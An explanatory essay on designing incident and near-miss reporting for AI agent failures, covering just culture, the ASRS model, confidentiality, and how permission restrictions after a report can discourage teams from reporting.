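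Wei and Heim describe the same conflict between learning from incidents and holding someone accountable for them. A voluntary system that sends reports straight to a regulator won't work if reporters expect fines. Few systems manage both learning and accountability, so Wei and Heim suggest separate systems may be necessary. Under New York's law, though, the office that receives developers' reports must consider passing them to the attorney general, who can sue developers for violations. That may be appropriate for serious incidents, which developers must report anyway, but it would be a poor way to collect voluntary accounts of near misses.

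When the storage company narrows an agent's permissions, the team loses the same hours of useful work whether or not the company intends a punishment. A permission can change without anyone being at fault, but the team's members will still take the lost hours into account before they report again.

The usual answer in safety science is a "just culture", in which people can report honest mistakes without punishment but remain answerable for reckless or malicious acts. James Reason helped popularize the term in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). Under ASRS, which works similarly, the FAA can waive a pilot's penalty and still correct the chart that misled the pilot. Likewise, the storage company can promise that a report won't affect anyone's performance review and still replace the credential that gave the agent too much access.

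The company can also apply the change to every team whose agent has the same fault. A team that reports is then no worse off than one that stays silent, and the change reduces more of the risk. But one report then inconveniences ten teams, whose members may resent whoever made it. Keeping the reporter's name confidential helps, and so does choosing a change that leaves the agents useful, such as sending deleted files to a trash area instead of banning deletions. Setting a date to review the restriction would also reassure teams that they won't lose the permission forever because of a report.

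Critics worry that immunity protects careless people. The FAA's conditions partly address this by excluding deliberate violations and repeat offenders. In *Just Culture* (2007), Sidney Dekker asks the harder question of who decides whether an act was an honest mistake. A manager who wants someone to blame can call almost any mistake reckless after the fact. The company can limit this by writing down examples beforehand. For instance, it could protect someone who approves a misleading prompt but not someone who switches off the sandbox against company policy.

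The case for protecting companies is weaker than the case for protecting individual employees. A developer that releases an unsafe agent may have profited from the decision, and its customers need to know about the danger. A reporting system can keep employees' reports confidential and still require companies to report serious harm publicly.

Counting near misses from the agents' logs avoids part of the problem. But if a team loses access whenever an error is logged, employees may start running agents from personal accounts, where the company has no logs.
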